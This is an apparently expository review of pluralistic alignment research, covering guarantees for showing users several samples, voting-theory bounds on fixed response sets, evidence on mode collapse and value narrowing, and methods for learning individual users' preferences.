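A slightly finer calculation improves this bound for rankings and for the noisy preferences that Cai and Zheng consider. For a given user and rival response, let z be the probability that one sample is worse than the rival's response. All four samples are worse with probability z⁴, which averages at most 1/5 under the guarantee. The average of z is therefore at most the fourth root of 1/5, about 0.67, so a single sample wins at least 33% of the time. The table compares the two bounds for a policy tuned for four samples.

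| Samples shown | Cai and Zheng's bound | Finer bound | Best policy for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 55% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 91% |

Showing ten samples instead of four doesn't improve the guarantee, because a fifth of users may want something that the policy never returns.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and the loss is often smaller. In the sleep example, with ties split at random, the best policy for four samples returns A 64% of the time. Users who read only one sample from it get the answer they prefer 53% of the time, compared with 60% from a policy that always returns A. But many products show one answer and offer another only if the user asks, and no single policy is best for both users who stop at the first answer and those who ask for more. A provider could train a separate policy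 for each number of samples, but it would then be maintaining several models again.

### Rivals that also offer a choice

If the rival offers ℓ responses instead of one, it beats the system only when at least one of them is better than all k samples. Each response does this with probability at most 1/(k+1), so the system's win rate is at least (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k+1). For example, nine samples guarantee a win rate of at least 70% against three responses. A system needs seven samples to guarantee a win rate of at least 50% against four responses.

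No system can guarantee more than k/(k+ℓ) in general, because users who score all responses equally are just as likely to pick any of the k + ℓ shown. This limit is 75% for nine samples against three, and 50% for two competing products that each show four. Cai and Zheng prove that a suitable policy reaches the limit if the rival's responses are also independent draws from a single policy. The proof again relies on shuffling. When both sides use the same policy, the best of the k + ℓ responses is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the system with probability k/(k+ℓ).

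A system that samples independently can't reach the k/(k+ℓ) limit against every rival, because a rival can coordinate its responses. For example, when the voters are arranged in a circle, a rival that offers two opposite candidates beats two independent draws at least 58% of the time, whichever policy the system draws from. Cai and Zheng leave open what the best guarantee is.

### Training by self-play

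To use the theorem, a developer has to find the equilibrium policy. The natural method is self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself and moves towards responses that do well. Some algorithms provably find the equilibrium for two players, but no general theory guarantees that self-play converges with three or more.

Cai and Zheng prove two partial results. First, if simple gradient training settles on a policy, that policy is a symmetric equilibrium. The second result applies to any learning algorithm with low *regret*, which is the amount by which the best fixed policy would have outscored the algorithm in hindsight. The developer saves the policy from each of T rounds of training. For each prompt, the system picks one saved policy at random and draws all k samples from it. This guarantees a win rate of k/(k+1) minus the average regret per round. Average regret typically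 shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. However, the provider has to store many versions of the model, which removes much of the benefit of having only one.

The revised paper avoids this by treating training as a contest between k samples from one policy and ℓ from another. With ties split at random, the same policy is optimal for both sides, so developers can train a single model against itself, using methods whose latest policy converges to the solution. Cai and Zheng also sketch a practical algorithm based on COMAL, an existing method for two-player alignment games:

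- Draw a batch of responses from the current model.
- For each response, estimate how often it wins when grouped with k − 1 others from the batch against a further ℓ.
- Raise the probability of responses with high estimates relative to those with low ones, with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy.
- From time to time, replace the reference copy with the current model.

The sleep example shows how this preserves variety. Suppose the model has almost stopped returning B, and developers train it with two of its samples competing against one rival sample. If the rival sample is A, the system wins 66.7% of the time with two A's and 70% of the time with an A and a B. Training therefore makes B more likely, until the model returns A 80% of the time and the two answers contribute equally to the win rate. Two-player Nash learning would make B rarer still, because B alone beats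 A only 40% of the time. Training with two samples can make B more common only if the model still returns it occasionally, since the algorithm can only reward responses that it samples.

This training also needs different data from the usual comparisons of two responses. Those comparisons can hide how users divide, which is also a problem when a provider looks for groups of users. If half of users rank three answers P-Q-R and the other half rank them R-Q-P, each pair splits users evenly, just as it would if rankings were spread evenly over all six orders. But nobody in the first population ranks Q first, while a third of users in the second do. To train for k samples, the developer needs data on how people choose among k + 1 responses, or a model of users that predicts those choices.

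Collecting such data is feasible for small k. Charikar and colleagues note that some developers already ask labellers to rank between four and nine responses. They suggest that asking for only the best and worst might be enough and would be less tiring. Training for nine samples would require judgements about ten responses, which is a lot to read if each is a page long.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for real language models. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with them and leave testing the algorithm to future work. In their theory, the trained policy is an exact equilibrium for a known population, while a developer would have to estimate the population and approximate the equilibrium.

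Their guarantee also assumes that users always pick the response they like best. A user who picks at random from k samples does no better than one who sees a single sample, so a policy tuned for nine samples is guaranteed to win only about 23% of the time, even by the finer bound. If users find their favourite 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random, the guarantee for nine samples drops from 90% to about 77%. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Cai and Zheng suggest that a "lightweight helper system" could choose instead, but the guarantee would then depend on how well that system predicts what each user wants.

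## Whether samples from one model differ enough to cover the users

In theory, k samples from a suitably trained model guarantee a win rate of k/(k+1), but extra samples help users only if they differ. A provider needs to know how often the k samples include the response each user wants, and whether one response from each of k different models would do better.

### How duplicates waste samples

If a policy returns a response with probability p, then k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one of them is that response with probability

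1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the sleep example, 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. If the policy returns A with probability p and B otherwise, the share of users who see their favourite is

0.6 · [1 − (1 − p)^k] + 0.4 · [1 − p^k].

With p = 0.8 and two samples, 96% of the users who prefer A see it, but only 36% of those who prefer B do, or 72% of users overall. With p = 0.6, the figures are 84% and 64%, or 76% overall, which is the highest overall share any value of p gives with two samples. The table also includes the policy that ordinary preference training produces with a weak penalty (β = 0.1).

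| Policy | Two samples | Four samples | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns A 98% of the time | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| Returns A 80% of the time | 72% | 84% | 96% |
| Returns A 60% of the time | 76% | 93% | 99.8% |

Two stored models, one that always returns A and one that always returns B, show every user their favourite with two responses. Two independent samples from one model can miss a user's favourite because they may be identical, which happens 52% of the time with the 0.6 policy. Any policy needs at least seven independent samples to show 99% of users their favourite.

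Duplicates waste more samples when tastes vary more. Suppose users fall into ten equally large groups, each with its own favourite. Ten stored models, one per group, serve everybody. If a single policy returns each of the ten favourites equally often, ten independent samples include the favourite of only 65% of users on average, and reaching 95% takes 29 samples.

Stored models still have an advantage when their responses vary. With β = 0.5, the model tuned for brevity returns A 88% of the time and the one tuned for thoroughness returns it 12% of the time. One sample from each shows just under 90% of users their favourite, compared with 75% for two samples from a policy that returns A and B equally often. More generally, if k models return a response with probabilities p₁, …, p_k, they all miss it with probability (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − p_k). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,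 this is at most (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is the average of the k probabilities. One sample from each model is therefore at least as likely to include any given response as k samples from a single policy that blends the models equally.

The comparison assumes that the provider has stored models that match its users' preferences. If the provider has stored only a terse model and a thorough one, they may never return the medium-length answer C, while a single model with varied outputs might.

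### How many fixed responses are enough

A provider could also show everyone the same k responses. Voting theorists have studied how large such a set must be, using committees of candidates instead of sets of responses. They call a committee *α-undominated* if, for every candidate outside it, less than a fraction α of voters prefer that candidate to every member of the committee. When α is one half, the committee is called a *Condorcet winning set*.

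One candidate is not always enough, because preferences can form a cycle, and two may not be enough either. Charikar and colleagues report that Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, who posed the question, showed that a winning set never needs more than about log₂ m of the m candidates. Some candidate always beats at least half of the others in head-to-head votes, so a winning set can be built by adding that candidate, removing everyone it beats, and repeating. For 1,000 candidates, this gives a set of ten. Charikar and colleagues also cite a 2020 result implying that 32 candidates are enough, however many are standing. They reduced this to six in 2024, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced it to five.

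Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short version of the proof, which uses the same arithmetic as the sleep example:

- Pick a threshold t between 0 and 1. For a given distribution over candidates, say that a voter ranks a candidate high if the voter prefers it to a random draw with probability above t. A fixed-point theorem shows that some distribution exists for which at most a fraction 1 − t of voters rank any given candidate high.
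- Draw k candidates independently from this distribution. A draw covers a voter if the voter ranks everything they prefer to it high. Each draw fails to cover a given voter with probability at most t, so all k fail with probability at most t^k. At least one committee must do as well as the average, so some committee leaves at most a fraction t^k of voters uncovered.
- A voter who prefers an outsider to the whole committee is either uncovered or ranks the outsider high. At most a fraction 1 − t + t^k of voters can do so.

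With five candidates and t = 0.67, that comes to 46.5%, which is less than half. With four, the best choice of t gives 52.8%, so the proof does not show that four are enough.

For some populations, however, every committee of k candidates leaves a share of voters arbitrarily close to 2/(k+1) who prefer some outsider to all its members. The table compares these limits with the guarantee for k random samples. Each figure is the share of users who might prefer some other response to everything they are shown.

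| Responses shown | Best proven limit for a fixed set | Lowest limit possible for a fixed set | k samples from the best policy, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33% | 17% |
| 8 | 35.0% | 22% | 11% |

Charikar and colleagues conjecture that the third column gives the true answer. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) confirmed this by computer for every election with fewer than nine candidates. It is still unknown whether three or four candidates are always enough in larger elections.

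Random sets have better guarantees than fixed ones because a rival has to choose its response before the system draws its samples, whereas it can search for a response that many users prefer to everything in a fixed set. To ensure that at most 10% of users prefer any given outside response, a provider with a fixed set needs at least 19 responses for some populations, and the formula above shows that 47 are always enough. Nine random samples achieve the same on average over many draws, but any one draw may leave out a response that far more than 10% of users would have preferred.

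These are worst cases, and a fixed set is better when the provider knows what users want, as in the sleep example.

Zilberstein and colleagues note that the theorem also applies when the candidates are AI models rather than their outputs. If users can rank whole models, a provider can choose five from any collection, however large, so that no majority of users prefers another model to all five. Unlike PALM's guarantee, this one doesn't assume that preferences are weighted sums of known rewards. But it is much weaker, because up to 46.5% of users might prefer the same model outside the five, and it doesn't limit how much they lose by not having that model.

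Some providers may want users to have more than one good option, for instance because people reading several answers can overlook a good one. Song and colleagues prove that with a set of 19 answers, at least half of users will prefer two or more of them to any given answer outside the set.

### What real models return

The theory of random samples assumes a policy with enough variety, but preference training reduces the variety of a model's responses. Cai and Zheng cite 2024 work by Kirk and colleagues on this loss, called *mode collapse*. They also cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues of reasoning problems, where a model succeeds if any of its attempts is correct. With many attempts, models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than their base models.

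*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compares the values people prefer with those models express. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts such as requests for travel recommendations. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was the ordinary response of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The analysis contrasts secular with traditional values, and self-expression with survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security).

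The team then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and used GPT-4o to judge which values the responses expressed. On the prepared responses, its labels matched the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Four ordinary samples from one model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help.

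Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One such user might want comfort that draws on their faith, and another might want secular advice. The first user could read four samples from one model and find that all four give secular advice.

The survey does not show that most people dislike what models write. In every country, preferences varied widely but centred on balanced responses, which may satisfy many users. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' scores match only 41% of people's scores, but they count a match when both of a person's scores are at least as high as the lowest model scores. That test does not measure whether the person would accept a response. Their main analysis also leaves out the cases where a participant's favourite response was an ordinary sample from Llama.

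Since the 21 models lean the same way, showing users one response from each of four companies' models may offer little more variety than showing four from one model. A provider would have to tune its models to differ, and the usual data may not allow that. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards each of the four values using PRISM, a collection of human choices among responses from 21 models. Four standard methods, including DPO, worked poorly because the responses people had compared rarely differed in these values.

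*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. Its best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", for which it reports two clusters of responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the responses with several methods, including having a language model label what each metaphor compares time to, and none supported the two clusters.

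Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which was the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles advice about tax, even if their writers have nothing else in common. Much of the reported similarity disappears once the comparison allows for this, but not all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues do not settle whether the hivemind is real. General similarity scores give a provider a poor guide to how many users a set of samples covers, because two metaphors can score as similar and still appeal to different people.

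### How training narrows a model's defaults

Surveys of finished models can't show which part of training caused the narrowing. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, addressed this with a controlled experiment. They used questions from CDEval, a test that pairs each everyday scenario with two possible actions expressing opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The test covers six pairs of values. They fine-tuned 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one towards each side of each pair, and tested them on questions they had held back.

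After a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, the copies chose the favoured side on nearly all the held-out questions, even when the original model had leaned the other way and even on topics the training questions did not cover. Training on multiple-choice questions also shifted the positions models took in open-ended answers. Dierking and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning.

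These experiments used training data chosen to favour one side. Commercial models learn from data with many aims and some disagreement, so the results show what one-sided training can do but don't measure how far any commercial model has collapsed. In theory, though, a small majority in the data can have a similar effect if the KL penalty is weak, as in the sleep example.

### Asking for several different answers at once

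The simplest remedy is to ask the model for variety. Zhang and colleagues prompted models to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output. Although the prompt named neither traditional nor survival values, the average share of sets with at least one response expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

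Zhang and colleagues call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The model writes each response based on the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do when sampling independently. The method is a low-compute approximation of the policies in Cai and Zheng's theory that write all k responses jointly.

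The formula for duplicates gives a rough estimate of how large the improvement is. If each ordinary sample had the same chance of being traditional, a 15% success rate with four samples would imply a 4% chance per sample. Reaching 60% would then take 23 samples, and reaching 53% for survival values would take nine. The chance surely varies between prompts, so even more samples would be needed, because extra samples help little on prompts where traditional responses almost never appear.

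Schaeffer and colleagues also find that prompting reliably increases measured diversity, which contradicts Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that only changes to training would be enough. Models therefore fail to produce varied samples partly because of how they behave by default. However, 40% of the sets in Zhang's experiment still had no traditional response, and the scores show only that different values appeared, not how good the responses were.

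When Zhang and colleagues built comparison data from these more varied sets, all four alignment methods also became better at steering models towards each value. One model prompted for variety produced more useful data than ordinary samples from 21 models. They used the approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, in which at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. A provider could use such data to tune a family of models or to train a single model to give varied responses.

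### Writing each candidate for a different value

A provider that knows which values matter can request one response for each. For the sleep question, it could ask once for a terse answer and once for a thorough one. If the model follows both instructions, the two responses will include every user's favourite, just as responses from two stored models would.

One-sided training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions to answer according to a particular value. Dierking and colleagues told their fine-tuned models to answer according to the value that training had opposed. The models could do this at first, but with further training they chose the favoured side regardless of the instruction. In most failures, the models also could not identify which of the two answers expressed the requested value, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The ability also declined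 when models wrote answers in their own words, but it did so later in training.

The damage was largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the affected Llama models to identify which answer matched a stated value. Success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. Some of the improvement may come from the similar wording of the two tasks, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a narrow default and produce other kinds of answers on request.

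Naming a group or value may not be enough to produce a faithful answer. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, compared naming a group in the prompt with adding examples of its opinions. They generated the examples without human labels, by searching for the set of answers that a base model could best predict from one another. With these examples, Llama-3.1-70B predicted a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time on a test of national opinions, roughly eight percentage points more than when the prompt only named the country. Examples based on real survey answers gave 71.2%. The generated examples improved results a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not significantly improve them for Nigeria and Russia, and made them worse for Brazil.

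*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and alters the model's internal activations. Its system picks the six values most relevant to a question from a list of 31. It writes one draft for each value, adding a direction associated with that value to the activations, and a main model then merges the drafts into one answer. The table shows the percentage of relevant values that an automatic checker found in answers about health. For comparison, it includes a method that prompts a single model to play different personas and one that merges comments from separately fine-tuned models.

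| Main model | No intervention | Persona prompts | Separately fine-tuned models | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 30.2 | 22.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 44.3 | 22.3 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 22.3 | 14.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 42.7 | 25.1 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 21.1 | 18.1 | 34.9 |

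VISPA improved coverage for all seven models. Persona prompts improved it for five and did better than VISPA on the two Qwen models, but reduced it for Gemma and ChatGPT. Separately fine-tuned models reduced coverage in six of the seven cases. This may not be evidence against keeping a family of models, because nobody had tuned those models for the values in this test, and the main model may have dropped some viewpoints when it merged the comments. A user who read the drafts separately might see more viewpoints, or might find several of the drafts unhelpful.

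### Training for variety

Developers can also change what they reward, as in Cai and Zheng's self-play training. Dierking and colleagues propose another method, in which the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear and penalizes departures from that target. The model maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − γ · KL(p ‖ q),

where p gives the share of responses that express each perspective, q is the target, and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. They prove that the best policy leaves the relative probabilities of responses within each perspective as ordinary training would set them. Only the shares of the perspectives change. If ordinary training gives perspective s a share of p₀(s), the new share is proportional to

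p₀(s)^(β/(β+γ)) · q(s)^(γ/(β+γ)).

In the sleep example with β = 0.1, adding the new penalty with a target of 60/40 and γ = 0.9 lowers the probability of A from 98% to 68%. The share of users who see their favourite in two samples rises from 61% to 75%. As β approaches zero, ordinary training eliminates B, but with the penalty the policy still returns B about 30% of the time.

Unlike the theory, Dierking and colleagues' implementation pools responses to all the prompts that involve a given value and compares the total with the target, because estimating the shares for each prompt would take many samples. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always giving short answers to 60% of prompts and long ones to the rest. Repeated samples for any one prompt would then all be short or all be long. Dierking and colleagues argue that matching the target across prompts is the more natural goal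 for a deployed model. That may be true for a product that shows one answer, but a provider that shows several samples needs them to differ on each prompt.

The evidence for the method is preliminary. In two experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the model towards a rewarded value on one dimension while bringing the mix of views on another dimension closer to the target. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether several samples from the resulting model served more users.

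### What automatic scores leave out

None of these studies measures how many real users find an acceptable answer among k samples. In Zhang's survey, people chose among four responses, but the researchers had selected three of them to differ. Choosing a favourite also doesn't show whether a person would have been content with it or with one of the others. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of interfaces that show several personas at once, reports that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated metrics or expert annotation instead of the experience of actual users.

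Samples may be much more likely to include an answer the user finds acceptable than the user's favourite. If a user would accept any of several responses, the chance that k samples include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is their combined probability. Someone who accepts 30% of what a model writes will find something suitable among four samples 76% of the time, even if their favourite almost never appears. For someone who accepts only 5%, the figure is 19%. Researchers could find out how many users are of each kind by showing people ordinary samples and asking them to mark every response they would accept. To compare the options directly, the same people could judge four answers that one model wrote together and one answer from each of four separately tuned models.

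## Who knows what the user wants, and how they find out

The options differ most in when somebody has to know the user's preference. A provider that stores or averages models needs to know it before the model writes anything. With inference-time selection, users only have to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than describing one.

### How often the provider must guess right

In the sleep example, 60% of users prefer the short answer A and 40% prefer the long answer B. Suppose a provider stores one model that always returns A and another that always returns B. The share of users who get their preferred answer is then the share sent to the right model. Two samples from a single model include the preferred answer for 72% of users if the model returns A 80% of the time, and for 76% if it returns A 60% of the time. Two stored models therefore do better only if the provider sends more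 than 72% of users to the right model in the first case, or more than 76% in the second.

The table gives the break-even for several alternatives. The last column is for β = 0.5, where the stored models are less consistent and each returns its own answer 88% of the time.

| Alternative to two stored models | Users who see their favourite | Accuracy needed, consistent models | Accuracy needed, β = 0.5 |
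|---|---|---|---|
| Always return A | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Two samples, A 80% of the time | 72% | 72% | 79% |
| Two samples, A 60% of the time | 76% | 76% | 84% |
| Four samples, A 60% of the time | 93% | 93% | impossible |

These figures also assume that people who want a short answer about sleep want short answers to everything. If people want something other than their usual preference on one prompt in five, even perfect routing satisfies them only 80% of the time. The provider then has to route 93% of users correctly to match the 76% in the third row.

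Users choose a model once but choose among samples at every prompt. Over 100 prompts, someone who sees two samples each time reads 200 answers and makes 100 choices. With a stored model, they read 100 answers and choose once. The provider could show both models' answers side by side for the first few prompts. If users pick the answer from the model that suits them 80% of the time, the majority of three choices identifies that model 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94% of the time. A few comparisons at the start may be enough to make routing each user to one model the better option.

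With several fine-tuned models, only users who end up with the wrong model get wrong answers, and they get them at every prompt until they switch. With two samples from the 60/40 policy, everyone sometimes misses their favourite answer. This happens 16% of the time for users who prefer A and 36% of the time for users who prefer B.

### Asking users to set the weights

The simplest way to learn users' preferences is to ask them how much they care about each reward. Kim and colleagues warn that the answers can be misleading. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness might set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, but the resulting model might still not behave as the user intended.

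One reason is that the weights multiply scores whose scales are arbitrary. Suppose a user wants helpfulness to count three times as much as harmlessness, and so sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 1 and harmlessness scores from 0 to 10, moving from the worst score to the best adds 0.75 to the weighted total for helpfulness and 2.5 for harmlessness. Harmlessness then counts more than three times as much as helpfulness.

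The answer a user gets also depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β, which users never see. In the sleep example, a user who gives brevity a weight of 0.75 gets the short answer 73% of the time if β is 0.5 and 99% of the time if β is 0.1.

Kim and colleagues suggest offering a small portfolio of models as a menu of presets, with example responses, to people who can't specify their weights. Users can then compare responses instead of numbers. This works only if the menu is short and the examples answer questions like those users will go on to ask.

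Users can also describe what they want in words. For something like "keep it short", this is easy and probably better than any of the methods below. But *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) argues that putting complex tastes into words takes effort and gives imprecise results.

### Finding one good answer with a few comparisons

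Pădurean and colleagues' method, UserAlign, asks users to compare pairs of responses to the question they have just asked. A model first generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. Half are ordinary samples with high randomness. For the other half, the model proposes interests that different people might have and generates one response for each.

A separate network turns each response y into a list of numbers, φ(y), so that similar responses get similar lists. UserAlign describes the user by a list of weights θ on these numbers. It assumes that the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of θ · φ(y), and repeats these steps:

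- Find the θ that best explains the user's choices so far, and the set of all θ that remain plausible.
- Take the response with the highest score under the best θ. Pair it with the response that could beat it by the widest margin under some plausible θ.
- If that margin is below a chosen threshold, return the leading response. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the two.

In the version with a full statistical guarantee, the plausible set shrinks slowly, because any choice might have been a mistake. UserAlign speeds this up by treating every choice as exact, so that each one rules out every θ that would have favoured the rejected response. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic for short sessions in which people know what they want. If the choices contradict each other and rule out every θ, UserAlign uses the best-fitting one.

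A comparison has only two outcomes, so no method can be sure of identifying the best of 20 responses with fewer than five comparisons. Eliminating one response at a time would take 19. UserAlign can need fewer because each choice also provides information about similar responses that the user hasn't seen.

Pădurean and colleagues tested this on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants compared responses to a question about food or to a request for an image, then judged the selected response against the default response, which the model generated without randomness. The table shows how often participants who used their own preferences chose the selected response over the default. Results were similar or somewhat better for participants who played an assigned character.

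| Task | Comparisons | Random response from the pool | Selection after random comparisons | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 20 texts | 5 | 44% | 73% | 79% |
| Food, 20 texts | 10 | 44% | 77% | 86% |
| Images, 40 images | 10 | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Images, 40 images | 20 | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Most of the benefit came from asking people at all. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the results for images don't show that UserAlign's pairs were better than random ones. People also liked a random response from the pool less often than the default, so a varied pool disadvantages users who don't choose from it.

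The average session took about seven and a half minutes, including the final judgements, which is longer than most people would spend getting a dinner suggestion. UserAlign also starts from scratch with each question, and Pădurean and colleagues suggest using answers to earlier questions to reduce the number of comparisons.

### Learning about one user from many others

To use what it learns from one prompt on the next, a provider needs a description of the user that applies to every prompt. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far too many possible responses to try on a single user, so the provider also has to learn from other users with similar tastes.

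*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) proposes PReF, which, like the method of Park and colleagues, learns features of responses from everybody's comparisons. A new user then has to supply only enough choices to estimate a short list of personal weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also infers a personal reward from the user's earlier choices. A provider can use such a reward either to train a model or to pick among finished samples.

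PAL, a method from Chen and colleagues, describes each user as a blend of prototypes. One version gives each user an *ideal point*, an imaginary perfect response, and assumes that the user prefers whichever response is closer to it. Someone halfway between a terse prototype and a thorough one can therefore like the medium-length answer C best, which is impossible if preferences are a weighted sum of brevity and thoroughness.

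PAL worked well on disagreement that Chen and colleagues simulated. They added colour filters to pairs of images and created two groups of artificial users who liked different filters. PAL predicted 95.2% of these users' choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward function. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, its accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

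Chen and colleagues blame the data for this. Its collectors gave labellers strict instructions and kept only those whose choices matched the collectors' own often enough. In a similar dataset of images, labellers agreed on 94% of the pairs that more than one had judged. Such data can't show whether PAL would help with users who follow their own tastes. Chen and colleagues' simulations also showed that modelling differences between users can make predictions worse when there are too few choices per user.

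Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, ran a harder test on PRISM, the collection of choices in which people follow their own preferences. They trained several personal reward models on it and adapted them to 139 new users, using about 15 comparisons per user. A single reward model for everyone predicted 64.5% of the new users' choices, compared with 62.5% for PAL and 62.7% for a version of PReF that they had modified to score single responses. So 15 comparisons per person were not enough for these methods to beat the single model. Kim and colleagues add that such data is costly to collect for every user and may be noisy or go out of date.

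### Putting past choices in the prompt

A provider can skip the reward function and show the model the user's earlier choices. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a single model to use such examples. At each training step, they pick a simulated user, put a few of that user's choices in the prompt, and adjust the model to favour the response that user prefers on a different question. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one without a change to its parameters.

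Four choices, each between two responses, can distinguish at most 2⁴, or 16, kinds of user, and eight can distinguish at most 256. In an extended version, the model first uses these choices to write a description of the user, such as "family-oriented", and then uses that description when answering.

Singh and colleagues generated more than a million preferences for simulated users and used them to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. An AI judge was given each simulated user's description and compared answers from different systems with the original model's. The table shows how often the judge preferred each system's answers.

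| System | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in its prompt | 63% |
| FSPO | 83% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90% |
| Original model with the user's true description in its prompt | 91% |

The last row suggests that the original model could already write for these users when given a description of them, and that the difficulty was getting that information. However, the judge used the same description, which favours systems that have it or can reconstruct it.

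Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on 50 real people with 11 questions. Participants preferred its answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied example answers 72% of the time. But it isn't clear how much of this preference came from using information about the user. On the simulated users, a model given ordinary preference training, apparently with no information about the individual, won 72% of comparisons with the original model. The human study did not include such a model.

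Simulated users may also be easier to understand than real ones. Zollo and colleagues compared two ways of simulating 1,000 people who choose among eight good answers to the same prompt. When they told a reward model to judge as a person of a given description would, one answer won a majority of votes on about 90% of prompts. When they built each user from a random mixture of ten reward models, one answer won a majority on only about half. They don't claim these mixtures resemble real people, but the comparison suggests that simulations based on descriptions can understate disagreement.

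### One policy for users the provider can't tell apart

Sometimes the provider has no information about what the user wants, for instance when someone without an account types a first prompt. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* derives the best single policy for this case. Suppose each type of user has its own reward function, and let r̄(y) be the average reward of response y across users. Maximising r̄ with the usual KL penalty gives the same formula for the best policy as with a single user, with r̄ in place of r.

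The reason for using an average is that choices reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward of one type changes none of that type's choices, but it can change which type is worst off. A provider that has only choices therefore cannot determine which response maximises the reward of the worst-off type. It can still determine which response has the highest average reward, because the extra 10 raises every response's average by the same amount.

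Under this rule, the best answer depends on how many people prefer it and how strongly. Suppose A scores 2 more than B for the 60% who like the short sleep answer, and B scores 4 more than A for the other 40%. On average, B scores 0.4 more than A. Yet in a large set of anonymous comparisons, A wins 54% of the time, just as it would if everyone slightly preferred A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no amount of anonymous data is enough to learn the ranking by average reward.

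DPO, which trains directly on such data, ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random user prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. The paper gives an example with three equally common types of user. The first scores a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second swaps the long and short scores. The third scores the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but DPO ranks the medium one first because its Borda count is 50.3%, against 49.8% for each of the others. This ranking isn't obviously wrong, since every user gets some value from a medium summary, while two thirds of users get none from a long one, and the same is true of a short one.

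A clearer defect is that the Borda count depends on which alternatives the labellers see. The researchers examined 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 306 of them and the winner for 136.

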